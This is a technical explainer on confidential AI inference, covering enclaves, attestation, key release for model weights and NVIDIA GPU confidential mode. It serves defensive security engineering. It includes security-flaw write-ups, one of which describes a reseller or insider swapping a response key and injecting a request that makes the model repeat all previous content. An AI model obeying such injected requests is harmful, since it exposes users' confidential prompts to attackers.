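# Confidential AI inference compared with calling a model API: the engineering problem

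## What does an enclave change about a model API call?

Confidential inference means running an AI model so that whoever operates the machine cannot read the prompts and answers, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or both. It is a form of confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. Disk encryption protects stored files, and TLS, the protocol behind https, protects data crossing a network, but a processor normally needs the data in readable form. Confidential inference keeps that readable form inside an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. The hardware isolates this region and encrypts it against the rest of the machine, and the enclave can prove which software it is running.

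Most organizations use language models in a simpler way, through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends the prompt to the provider's servers in a web request, the servers send back an answer, and a contract limits what the provider may do with the text.

### The path of an ordinary request

Suppose a hospital's software sends a patient's discharge notes to a model provider to be summarized. The request travels over a TLS connection and includes an account key and the name of the model to use. Network operators between the hospital and the provider can see the request's destination, size and timing, but they cannot read the notes.

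That protection ends at the edge of the provider's network. There, a load balancer or gateway (a server that passes each request to a machine with room for it) holds the TLS key and decrypts the request. The notes are then in plaintext, so the provider's engineers could read them at the gateway, and so could a reseller's engineers if the hospital bought access through one. Providers often encrypt the notes again between internal servers, so someone tapping a cable in the data center can't read them, but the servers at both ends of each connection still have the key.

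The gateway forwards the request to an inference server, where a program on the CPU cuts the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model works with. *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré's account of a private-chat prototype from Stanford, points out that this CPU process handles both the plaintext and the model weights. Anyone with administrator rights on the machine can copy its memory. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential inference on commercially available chips, lists what sits between a prompt and the model on a typical server: the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the host's operating system, the telemetry that engineers use to monitor the service, and the administrative interfaces. Any one of them can expose the text. If the provider rents its servers, a cloud company controls the hypervisor, so that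 company's staff could also read the text.

The CPU passes the tokens to the GPU, which does most of the model's arithmetic. In the first phase, prefill, the GPU processes the entire prompt in one pass. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. To avoid repeating earlier work, the server stores two sets of numbers for each past token, called keys and values, in the KV cache. *OpenPcc* cites earlier research showing that these numbers are enough to reconstruct the prompt, so a leaked cache can be as bad as leaked text.

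Logs are the last place a prompt is copied, and they keep it longest. A crash report may include the request that caused the crash, a monitoring tool may keep samples of requests, and a misuse filter may save the prompts it flags. Support staff, safety reviewers, or an intruder who breaks in months later may be able to read these copies for as long as they exist. A court can also order the provider to produce them.

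### What a zero-data-retention contract covers

Customers with sensitive data usually rely on contracts to deal with stored copies. Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to keep prompts and answers after it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a version for eligible API customers in which the company also gives its own staff no access to the content and does not train on enterprise data unless the customer opts in. Automated safety checks still run on each exchange. If a check flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review because the law requires the company to report such material. Customers also can't count on getting these terms for every model. OpenAI notes that some recent frontier-model deployments have required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content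 for safety monitoring.

The promise is useful because nobody can steal or subpoena text that no longer exists. But it only covers the time after processing. During processing, the notes are still readable in the gateway, the CPU and the GPU. The hospital also can't observe whether the provider keeps its word, because the server returns the same summary whether it deletes the notes or secretly keeps them. The hospital therefore depends on audits, the provider's reputation and the threat of a lawsuit. A provider can even break the promise by accident, if an engineer leaves detailed logging switched on. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that people can audit those guarantees.

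### The same request through an enclave

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper from the security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, describes what an enclave adds to an inference server. Even the operating system's kernel cannot read the enclave's memory, and debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces do not work inside it. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave has loaded. For language models, the enclave is often a confidential virtual machine, which includes a complete operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that it manages itself, so a cloud employee who uses the hypervisor to dump that memory gets ciphertext.

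Before it sends the notes, the hospital's software now requests an attestation, checks that the attestation matches software the hospital trusts, and takes from it a public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. It uses that key to encrypt the notes so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The gateway still routes the request, but it handles ciphertext, and in *OpenPcc* it holds no session keys. The confidential virtual machine decrypts the notes, splits them into tokens and sends these over an encrypted link to a GPU that has its own protections. The enclave encrypts the summary before sending it back.

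Inside an enclave, the model still works on plain text, as Biderman and colleagues stress, and prefill, decode and the KV cache operate as usual, but in memory that the operator cannot read. The gateway can still learn which account sent a request, when, and roughly how long it was, unless the design adds something like a relay run by another company. Software inside the enclave could also still write the notes to a log if someone had programmed it to. Whether the notes are kept now depends on a program that an outsider can in principle inspect, rather than on a company's conduct. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the data's owner to be able to audit the program and confirm that it does not save, copy or log the data in a way that allows later access. *OpenPcc* is stricter and requires the server to wipe the decrypted prompt and its KV cache entries before the response leaves the machine.

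The hospital still has to trust all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold, which engineers call the trusted computing base. Biderman and colleagues included the user's own computer and the chips and firmware of NVIDIA and AMD, and meant to exclude the cloud provider. But the test machines they rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud ran closed-source virtual machine code and a full operating system, so the demonstration still required trust in Azure, as they acknowledge.

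### Whose secrets the enclave keeps

The hospital wants to protect its notes, and the company that built the model wants to protect the weights, which may have cost a great deal to produce. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore distinguish three parties. The model owner trained the model or adapted it using private data. The data owner supplies the prompts and receives the answers. The service provider supplies the computing, either as bare infrastructure on which the model owner builds a service or as a finished inference API such as Amazon Bedrock. One company can fill two of these roles. For example, a laboratory that serves its own model from its own data center is both model owner and service provider.

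A confidential system can hide user data, model weights, or both. Hiding one does not automatically hide the other, because they reach the enclave by different routes. In the white paper's reference design, the weights are encrypted in ordinary storage, and a key-management server releases the key only after checking the enclave's attestation. Prompts come from clients, and each client needs its own protected channel.

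Hiding the weights lets a developer run its model in someone else's cloud, or on a customer's premises, without handing over a usable copy. A RAND report on securing model weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic draw on, strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models dangerous enough to need protection from state-backed thieves. A service that runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, has only the user's data to hide.

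A buyer can't tell from the phrase "runs in an enclave" whether a product protects the customer's data or only the model's weights. If the TLS connection ends at the service provider, which then forwards the plaintext into the enclave, the provider can read everything the client sends, and the enclave protects only the weights. The hospital benefits only if its data stays encrypted until it is inside the enclave. Even then, a hospital that cannot verify what the enclave's program does must also trust the model owner, who may have written that program.

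### Computing on encrypted data instead

Cryptographers have proposed never decrypting the prompt on the server, even inside an enclave. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the client can open. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), whose system *Cerium* spreads such computations over several GPUs, note that the secrecy is mathematical and requires no trust in the server's hardware or software. But their server holds the model's weights in plaintext, so the scheme would not protect a model owner who distrusts the hosting company. The encryption by itself also doesn't guarantee that the server computed the right answer.

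Homomorphic encryption is too slow for now. *OpenPcc* reports that one homomorphic system, THOR, generates about 0.2 tokens per second, but that is the rate at which it processed input. Moon, Yoo and colleagues, in *THOR*, report that BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, took 10.43 minutes to process 128 input tokens on one NVIDIA A100 GPU, or about 0.2 tokens per second. BERT-base generated no text in the test; it judged whether pairs of sentences were paraphrases. Newer systems process input much faster. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, needed 25.3 seconds on eight H100 GPUs to prefill 128 private tokens with Llama-3-8B, a model about seventy times larger. Generating text is still very slow. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, report a little under 100 seconds for each output token from Llama-3-8B. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, report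 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token on a single A100 with their own method and 8.2 to 9.8 minutes with their re-implementation of Cachemir, so the lower figure may depend heavily on the setup. Even at 100 seconds per token, a 300-token summary of the hospital's notes would take more than eight hours. Enclaves also slow a model down, but engineers usually state that slowdown as a percentage.

### Other arrangements that vendors call private

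Vendors call several products "private" that need not involve an enclave. A dedicated endpoint reserves GPUs for one customer. With a private cloud account, the customer runs a model on virtual machines that it rents and administers. With on-premises hosting, the customer controls the physical machines as well. The table compares these products without an enclave and adds an enclave for contrast.

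| Arrangement | Who could read a prompt while the model runs | Who could read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shared API | The provider and any cloud company it rents from | The provider and any cloud company it rents from |
| Dedicated endpoint | The provider and any cloud company it rents from | The provider and any cloud company it rents from |
| Private cloud account | The customer's administrators and the cloud company | The customer's administrators and the cloud company |
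| On-premises hosting | The customer's administrators | The customer's administrators |
| Enclave that decrypts prompts inside | Nobody outside, if the hardware holds and the software leaks nothing | Depends on whether the design also hides the weights |

A dedicated endpoint keeps other customers off the hardware, but the operator can read as much as before. With a private cloud account, the model provider can no longer read the data, but the cloud company still can, because the host can examine the memory of an ordinary virtual machine.

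On-premises hosting removes every outside operator. For a hospital that accepts an open-weight model and has the staff to run it, this may well be the simplest answer. It works badly for proprietary models, because their owners would have to deliver the weights to the customer. An enclave on the hospital's premises could address this problem by hiding the weights from the hospital.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a scheme that keeps stored data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The customer then holds the stored copy, but the scheme doesn't determine who could read the text in memory while the model was processing it.

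### Operating an enclave and renting one

The hard part of confidential inference is configuring the processors, packaging the serving software so that outsiders can verify it, and keeping the service healthy without looking at the data inside. A customer can pay someone else to do this. Phala's product page, *Private Inference*, advertises a service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format and ends the encrypted connection inside a confidential virtual machine instead of at a load balancer. The largest providers are moving in the same direction. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI began a pilot with a small group of business customers in November 2026.

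A customer of such a service may only need to change a web address in its code and add a library that checks the attestation. The check is easy to leave out, and a customer who leaves it out is again relying on the operator's promise. Even with the check, the customer has much less work to do than the operator. How much harder confidential inference is than an API call therefore depends on whether a team plans to run the enclave itself or rent one through an ordinary-looking API.

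## How does a client check what code will read its prompt?

The hospital never sees the machine that will read its discharge notes, and whoever controls that machine can program it to claim falsely that it is an enclave. The hospital therefore needs evidence that the operator can't fake. Attestation provides this evidence in a statement that the processor signs with a key rooted in the chip. The statement identifies the loaded software by its measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a file that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The hospital's software compares the measurements with a list of values it already accepts, and sends nothing unless they match.

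### From the build to the first prompt

The comparison comes near the end of a procedure that begins when the operator builds the software.

1. The operator builds an image, a single package that holds the operating system, the inference server and their settings. The image has to stay fixed from then on, because a measurement describes one exact set of files. The model developer Cohere rents out enclaves under the name Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, each one starts from a read-only file system, and a policy restricts which programs may run. If staff could install programs after start-up, the measurement would describe the machine as it booted and not the machine that reads the notes.

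2. The operator publishes the measurements that the image should produce. The client has to get these values from a source it can authenticate, because a dishonest machine could otherwise supply a list that matches its own altered software.

3. The machine starts and records what it loads, stage by stage. On an Intel server, a register called MRTD covers the virtual firmware that launches the confidential virtual machine. Four more, RTMR0 to RTMR3, cover the firmware settings, the kernel, the operating system and finally the inference server. Software can add to these four but cannot overwrite them, because the processor computes each new value as hash(old value, new measurement). A program therefore can't erase the record that it was loaded. A client that looked only at MRTD would accept approved firmware with an altered inference server on top. *OpenPcc* names no other CPU register in describing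 its prototype client, although its design calls for comparing the project's published measurements.

4. The client sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the machine must include in its evidence. Without a nonce, an attacker could record a valid attestation from an honest machine and replay it later from a machine that runs something else.

5. The processor signs a quote that contains the measurements, and the GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings. NVIDIA fuses the GPU's signing key into the chip during manufacturing and never exposes it to software or to the host. Without signatures, the host could fill in whatever measurements it liked. Without the GPU's report, the notes could pass from a well-protected processor to a GPU with its debugging interface open.

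6. The client follows the signatures back to the chip makers, which are AMD or Intel for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU. It also checks that the maker has not revoked any certificate along the way. A client that skips this step would accept a quote that an attacker had signed with a homemade key.

7. The client compares the measurements with its accepted list, and checks that debugging is off and that the GPU is in confidential mode. This is an easy step to leave half done. *Is private inference real yet?*, a status page on private inference services, noted that the provider NEAR AI had set no list of accepted measurements at its gateway, so *Is private inference real yet?* warned that any Intel enclave with current firmware would pass. A genuine chip will sign a perfectly accurate quote for software that logs every prompt.

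8. The client confirms that the public key it has received belongs to the enclave that produced the quote. Otherwise someone between the two could forward the genuine quote and replace the key with their own. *OpenPcc* prevents this with one more hash. The enclave submits its public key along with its evidence, and Intel's verification service puts hash(nonce, public key) into the result it signs. The client computes the same hash from the key it received and rejects the session if the two differ.

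9. Only now does the client encrypt the prompt and send it. If the client sent the notes first and checked afterwards, a failed check could not bring them back.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two arrangements, one in which the client does the checking and one in which an outside service does it. On AMD machines, a proxy program on the customer's own computers sends the nonce and examines the processor's evidence. On Intel machines, an online service called the Intel Trust Authority challenges the enclave and issues a signed token that expires after a few minutes, and the proxy checks the token. The second arrangement gives the client less to do, but the client then relies on Intel to have checked the evidence properly, and that evidence may be a few minutes old. Intel also offers customers proof that the service that issued the token was running unmodified code in enclaves. In both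 arrangements, NVIDIA's own service checks the GPU against reference values that Intel calls "golden measurements".

The checks add little delay if clients reuse the result. In *OpenPcc*, collecting evidence and having the vendors' services verify it took about 2 seconds, or 3.3 seconds from a cold start. The client's own checks took 1.5 milliseconds. The gateway can reuse a signed token for up to five minutes, which brings the average delay over 100 requests to about 22 milliseconds per request. Biderman and colleagues measured 2 to 6 seconds of attestation at the start of each chat.

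### One request through a gateway

Suppose the hospital buys its access through a reseller. Its records software makes an ordinary-looking API call to a proxy on the hospital's own server, and the proxy runs the checks above. In *OpenPcc*'s scheme, the proxy then combines its private key with the enclave's public key, while the enclave combines its private key with the proxy's public key. Both calculations produce the same secret, which an eavesdropper can't work out from the public keys alone. Each side derives a session key from the secret, and the proxy uses that key to encrypt the notes, leaving readable only what the network needs to deliver them.

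The reseller's gateway reads the routing information and passes the ciphertext to the provider, where a load balancer chooses a machine. *OpenPcc* encrypts each session for one particular machine, which is awkward for a large service that moves requests between machines. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes an enclave that shares its decryption keys with other enclaves only after they have passed attestation, so any approved machine can open the request. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a proxy inside the protected machine that decrypts the notes and passes them to the model server.

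If the hospital's encrypted connection ended at the load balancer instead, the provider could read the notes there, as with an ordinary API. Every attestation check could still succeed, because the machine behind the load balancer would be a genuine enclave with approved software. The load balancer could also forward the notes to a second machine that had not passed any check. The attestation protects the hospital only if the client encrypts to a key that the attestation covers and if that key's private half stays inside attested enclaves.

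The summary also needs protection on its way back. Some services have the client send a separate public key, which the enclave uses to encrypt the answer. Miller reports that in a format that NEAR AI designed and the reseller Venice uses, this key travels in a header outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrites that header on every request. An insider at Venice, or someone who broke into its servers, could substitute their own key. The enclave would then encrypt the hospital's summary with the attacker's key, and the attacker could read it.

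That can also expose the prompt. Anyone can encrypt a message to a public key, so encryption alone doesn't identify who wrote an instruction. KTibow, the security researcher who reported the flaw, pointed out that Venice or the enclave provider Phala could insert a request to repeat all the previous content and then read the reply. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem.

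The remedy is to tie the answer's encryption key cryptographically to the prompt. *OpenPcc* uses one session key for both the prompt and the answer. The client's public key also travels unencrypted, but an attacker gains nothing by replacing it, because the enclave would then derive a different session key and fail to decrypt the prompt.

### Matching a measurement to source code

The hospital can confirm from a matching measurement that the machine runs the same image that someone approved. To learn what the image does, somebody has to read its source code and confirm that the image was built from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that auditing the source isn't enough on its own, because whoever controls the build, or an intruder on the build server, can add a function that is missing from the published code. They cite a 2016 security talk which showed that build tools for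 an earlier kind of Intel enclave were downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

A reproducible build lets other people check that an image came from a given source, because anyone who runs the same build on the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. One party publishes the image, and the others build their own copies only to compare with it. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as a timestamp inside a file. For an enclave, every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, assembling the container (a package with the program and the libraries it needs) and packaging the enclave image. Where that isn't possible, auditors can use tools such as BinDiff to compare the finished program with the source, which takes more judgement than checking for an exact match.

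By mid-2026, few services let an outsider rebuild the complete serving system and check it against its measurement. *OpenPcc* surveyed six earlier designs and concluded that none did. Apple, for example, published its server images but only part of the source and build process. Cohere now says that its image, container policy and inference program are open source and reproducibly built, so a customer or an independent auditor can rebuild them.

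### Public logs and relays

Even with reproducible builds, an operator could show different customers different lists of accepted measurements. It could approve a version that copies prompts, send the hospital's requests to it for an hour, and then delete the approval. A transparency log makes this hard to hide because it is a public record that people can add entries to but nobody can quietly remove them from. Cohere signs each release of its accepted-measurement policy and records it in a public log called Rekor. For AMD deployments, the customer's proxy downloads the policy from GitHub and installs it only if the signature is valid. A failure at GitHub could delay an update, but GitHub could not get the proxy to install a false policy.

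A log leaves evidence if an operator approves harmful code, but it doesn't prevent the approval, and someone has to check the log to find it. Miller notes that if logs also keep attestations, auditors can later work out which code ran on a particular day. A status badge on a website is much weaker evidence. Cohere displays a green shield beside each attested model but tells customers not to rely on it, because nothing connects the display to the machine that handled a given request.

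The operator could also use network addresses to pick out the hospital's requests and send only those to a compromised machine. Some services therefore pass traffic through a relay run by another company, using the Oblivious HTTP protocol. The relay sees the hospital's address but can't read the encrypted requests, and the operator's servers never see the address. Apple uses the network companies Fastly and Cloudflare as relays. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that if the relay companies colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and direct that user's requests to a compromised machine.

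Encryption keys can also reveal who is sending a request. A server that gives each client a different public key can tell clients apart by the key they use, even behind a relay. The security firm Trail of Bits found this weakness in Meta's Private Processing, even though the protocol's specification requires a defence against it. Apple defends against it by publishing its advertised keys in its transparency log, where anyone can check that all users get the same ones. A relay would also do little to hide the hospital's identity if each request included an account key that named the hospital.

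### Releasing the weights to the enclave

Like the hospital, the company that built the model needs to know what software a machine runs, in its case before it lets the machine decrypt the weights. The key service that holds the decryption key therefore acts as the client in the attestation procedure.

In the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends an attestation that includes a temporary public key. The service verifies the attestation, uses the public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights, and returns the result. Only the enclave can recover that key and decrypt the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with the enclave company Tinfoil that packages the weights as an encrypted container image, a format that cloud systems can already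 distribute. Red Hat calls the overall arrangement mutual attestation, because the model's owner checks the enclave before releasing the key and the user checks it before sending data.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the same procedure on Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of servers. The evidence covers the CPU, the GPU, the guest system, the inference program, the policy on what may run, and the workload's identity. The verifier does not release the key if any of these is unexpected or if the evidence is stale. The inference service accepts requests only after loading the model.

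The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key service runs. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient choice, and some of these services can recognize enclave attestations without extra work. But a thief who takes over the model owner's administrator account could edit the access policy to grant themselves permission, then decrypt the weights without touching an enclave. The cloud company could also get the key. Running the key service on the model owner's own machine removes that risk, but the owner then has to write software that checks attestations correctly, and a mistake could release the key to a fake enclave. The third choice is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key is never readable outside protected memory.

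For the most dangerous models, only the third choice is secure enough. RAND's scale for securing model weights has five levels, and the top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models that need protection from state-backed groups and, at the extreme, from the most capable states. At these levels, RAND calls for enclaves that resist physical attack, keys that the enclave itself generates and stores, and code that is specified in advance, audited and signed. These attackers can recruit an employee or break into a cloud provider, so any person or account that can release the key becomes a target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the owner may want to keep its own staff from accessing such weights from the start of training.

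A key service is hard to operate inside an enclave. Some current enclaves have no permanent storage of their own, so the service may have to run without interruption and keep its keys in encrypted memory, which a restart would erase.

Separating the weights from the program lets the operator use a general loader as the enclave's image, which works with many models and seldom changes. The image must not contain the model owner's secrets, since anyone may be able to inspect it. But the loader's measurement doesn't identify the weights, so the hospital can check which server program is running but can't tell which model it has loaded unless the accepted policy also covers a fingerprint of the weights.

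### A known program can still be a harmful one

An enclave can pass every check while its approved program writes each prompt to a log. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that confidential computing doesn't protect against a malicious image from the model provider, a vulnerable inference server, or an application that records what users send. The measurement identifies the program, but how sure the hospital can be that the program is safe depends on who has read the code and how carefully.

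Volunteers have done most of the code review for several services that compete on privacy. Miller knows of one professional audit of the software beneath NEAR AI's and Phala's services, a 2025 review of a framework called dstack, and of no private inference service that rewards people for reporting flaws. Volunteers find real problems, but their reviews offer limited protection. The app company teemoon reviewed every NEAR AI image from July 2026 and flagged control routes that needed no password, but it missed the two flaws that an attacker combined that November to run code inside the enclave.

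If the code is closed, the hospital can still compare the measurement with last week's or another customer's, which would expose a secret change, but it can't tell what the program does with its notes. NVIDIA suggests that companies can manage without full access to each other's source code if they agree on signed software, permitted network connections and rules for logging. For regulated data, it says, they may still need a source review or an outside audit. Limiting network connections reduces the risk even when nobody outside can read the code, because the program has fewer places to send the notes.

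Open-source services also depend on some closed code. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that outsiders can't inspect some low-level firmware and virtual devices from the chip makers and the cloud platform. On Microsoft's Azure, the first measurement of an AMD enclave covers Microsoft's firmware, which runs the virtual security chip that records everything loaded afterwards. NVIDIA's reference files identify many GPU measurements only by a number and a generic name. One developer who had worked through the procedure asked on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A match with these files confirms that the GPU runs what NVIDIA expects, but the customer has to trust NVIDIA about anything beyond that.

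### What the operator has to maintain

A team that runs its own enclaves has to keep updating all of this machinery, which a team calling an ordinary API never sees.

| What the team maintains | What forces a change | What happens if the team neglects it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted measurements | New system images, inference servers and settings | Clients refuse healthy machines, or keep accepting flawed old ones |
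| Certificates and revocation data | Expiry dates and withdrawn keys | Checks fail on sound hardware, or clients trust a compromised chip |
| Firmware and GPU drivers | Security patches from the chip makers | Known holes stay open, or machines report versions that no policy accepts |
| Client verifiers | New policies, keys and evidence formats | Customers can't connect, or turn the check off |
| Key service and its rules | New weights, new keys and retired images | New machines can't load the model, or retired ones still can |
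| Approval of each release | Any change to a measured component | The key service refuses to release the weights |

To fix a serious bug in an ordinary inference server, an engineer installs the patch and restarts the machines. Under NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, an enclave team should also record the new measurements, approve the policy change and keep the old values in case it has to roll back. These steps apply even in an emergency. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets staff restart or replace a failed machine, but if they change a measured component, the key service withholds the weights until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. Clients' accepted lists must also include the new measurement, or the clients will refuse to connect to the repaired service.

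The team wants to keep the previous release available in case the new one fails. But if it withdrew that release because of a security flaw, an attacker could start the old image and request the weights, and the image would pass attestation because it is a genuine release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The team can prevent it only by removing the old measurement from the key service's rules. Firmware can also prevent a rollback. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that servers on version 1.8.0 or later of its Hopper system firmware cannot return to version 1.7.1 or earlier.

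Clients also have to choose between security and availability when firmware is updated. After Intel publishes a patch, machines that haven't installed it start to report that they are out of date. Rejecting these machines may cut a client off from a service whose cloud provider is slow to update, but accepting them may mean trusting a processor with a known weakness. Cohere shows the out-of-date status as a warning and advises customers with sensitive workloads to review it. *OpenPcc*'s client also accepts out-of-date machines.

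The team also has to test that its checks reject what they should. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes tests with an unapproved image, altered launch settings, a GPU outside confidential mode, and expired certificates. In each case, the machine must not receive the key. If the key service goes down, a machine that is starting up must stop with an error instead of loading the model another way.

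According to Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API*, customers who rent an enclave use the same request format as for the company's standard service, but must send requests through the verifying proxy instead of directly to the endpoint. The hospital therefore must install, update and run one extra program. It also needs a rule for what to do when the proxy refuses a connection, which may be due to a missed update or an attempted interception. If staff switch to an unprotected API, the operator can read the notes.

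## How is the GPU brought inside the protected boundary?

The confidential virtual machine keeps the operator from reading the hospital's notes while they are inside it, but the model runs on a GPU, a separate chip with its own memory. The notes and the model's weights reach the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and the devices in a server. The operator controls that link and can attach recording equipment to it. An administrator may not even need the equipment, because the host can normally read a GPU's memory through an address window that the GPU opens to it, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design.

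The CPU enclave also prevents the GPU from fetching data in the usual way, straight from the server's memory. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the GPU doesn't have, and it blocks devices from reading that memory. The virtual machine could copy the notes to ordinary shared memory, where the GPU could read them, but then the host could read them too.

### Native and bridged accelerators

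Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include an accelerator (a GPU or another chip built for AI) in the protected boundary, each with two variants. An accelerator with native protection is itself an enclave, with its own attestation, and decrypts the data it receives. In a bridged design, the accelerator lacks these features or the operator doesn't use them, and the CPU enclave treats the accelerator as an extension of itself.

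| Design | Where the prompt is readable | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Native, with keys only in the accelerator | The accelerator | The accelerator's maker and the software on it |
| Native, with a CPU enclave | The CPU enclave and the accelerator | Both chip makers and the software in both enclaves |
| Bridged, with access limited to the enclave | The CPU enclave, the link and the accelerator | The CPU maker, the accelerator, whatever enforces the access rule, and that nobody taps the link |
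| Bridged, with a whole virtual machine as the enclave | The virtual machine, the link and the accelerator | The same, plus a full operating system and its services |

Keeping the keys only in the accelerator requires the least trust, because the server's CPU just passes along ciphertext. But current inference servers cut text into tokens and schedule requests on the CPU, so that work would have to move to the accelerator or the client. NVIDIA instead pairs the GPU with a CPU enclave, which its confidential mode requires.

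Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the bridged approach "is not airtight", because data crosses from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator still needs some protection of its own, such as isolated memory and disabled debugging. If the cloud company's hypervisor enforces the rule that only the enclave may use the accelerator, the user must again trust the cloud company.

### Starting a GPU in confidential mode

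The first GPU sold with native protection was NVIDIA's H100, part of its Hopper generation. The operator turns on confidential mode through a setting stored on the GPU's board, and the mode takes effect at the next reset. The GPU then runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and blocks the host from accessing it. Data inside the region is in plaintext, as in the CPU enclave.

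Gu and colleagues tested how much the host can still see. They read the H100's entire 16 MB window of control registers, four bytes at a time, with the mode off and then on. With it off, about 8% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned a nonzero value. NVIDIA hasn't published what those registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them readable is harmless.

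Next, the NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine sets up a secure session with a small processor on the GPU. They use SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices, and agree on a shared secret by exchanging public keys, as the hospital's proxy and the enclave do. On an H100, the driver and GPU derive 44 keys from this secret, with separate keys for different kinds of traffic and for each direction. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), applications can use the GPU only after attestation succeeds. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory.

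Much of this is hard to check from outside. Gu and colleagues had to piece the design together from patents, open driver code and intercepted messages, and the public accounts don't always agree. In a talk, NVIDIA said that one internal processor produces the GPU's attestation, but the company's patents give that job to a different one. Both processors are inside the protected boundary, so the difference may not matter for security.

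### Copying data through bounce buffers

The driver and the GPU exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also read. To send the hospital's notes, the driver encrypts the tokens inside the virtual machine and puts the ciphertext in the bounce buffer. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into protected memory. Answers come back the same way in reverse. *PipeLLM* (2024) stresses that this encryption is separate from the encryption of the virtual machine's own memory, so the processor does extra work for every copy.

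The cipher, AES-GCM, combines the key with a number that changes for every message, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts. The sender and receiver each count messages, and the receiver uses its own count instead of accepting one from the sender. If the host records a valid message and sends it again, the authentication check fails because the receiver's count has changed.

The CPU's share of this encryption runs on one core per GPU because NVIDIA's current software handles each GPU's secure session in a single thread pinned to that core (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). When Asad and Grunseid raised the number of threads sending data to one GPU from 1 to 16, the transfer rate fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second. The message counts require both ends to process messages in order, but AES-GCM lets several cores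 work on different parts of the same message. The limit therefore seems to come from the software, and NVIDIA could perhaps remove it.

For now, operators can make that core faster or use more GPUs, since each GPU has its own session. NVIDIA's operations guide recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer for encryption because it makes better use of recent processors' instructions. The limit matters most when a server loads weights or moves a KV cache between CPU and GPU. Once both are in GPU memory, little data crosses the link.

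### Encrypting the commands

The CPU also tells the GPU what to calculate by launching kernels, small GPU programs that each do one job, such as a matrix multiplication. A launch command includes memory addresses and sizes, so an operator who could rewrite it might make the GPU do the wrong work or put data in the wrong place. NVIDIA encrypts and signs the commands and the kernels before they cross PCIe.

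Gu and colleagues traced how this works for memory-management commands, because NVIDIA publishes that part of its driver. The driver encrypts a batch of commands and leaves it in shared memory. A short, fixed routine already in the GPU's protected memory copies the batch in, decrypts it and starts it. The GPU then writes an encrypted completion signal to shared memory, where the driver keeps checking for it.

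The path that ordinary kernel launches take is less certain, because the code involved is closed. Gu and colleagues suggest that launches go through a security processor called SEC2, while Asad and Grunseid write that they go to the GPU System Processor, which runs the GPU's control functions. SEC2 seems more likely, because Gu and colleagues found that the GPU System Processor communicates only with the driver in the operating system's kernel, and they saw no sign of individual launches in that communication.

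Gu and colleagues found that the channel to the GPU System Processor encrypted the contents of commands but not the queue positions or message headers. The host can therefore watch activity on the channel and may be able to make the GPU repeat or skip a command.

### One decode step

Suppose the model has written 40 tokens of the hospital's summary and is about to generate the next. The weights and the KV cache are already in the GPU's protected memory. The inference server, running in the confidential virtual machine, selects which customers' requests to process together in this step and prepares a few small inputs, such as each request's position in its text. It sends these inputs to the GPU through the bounce buffer.

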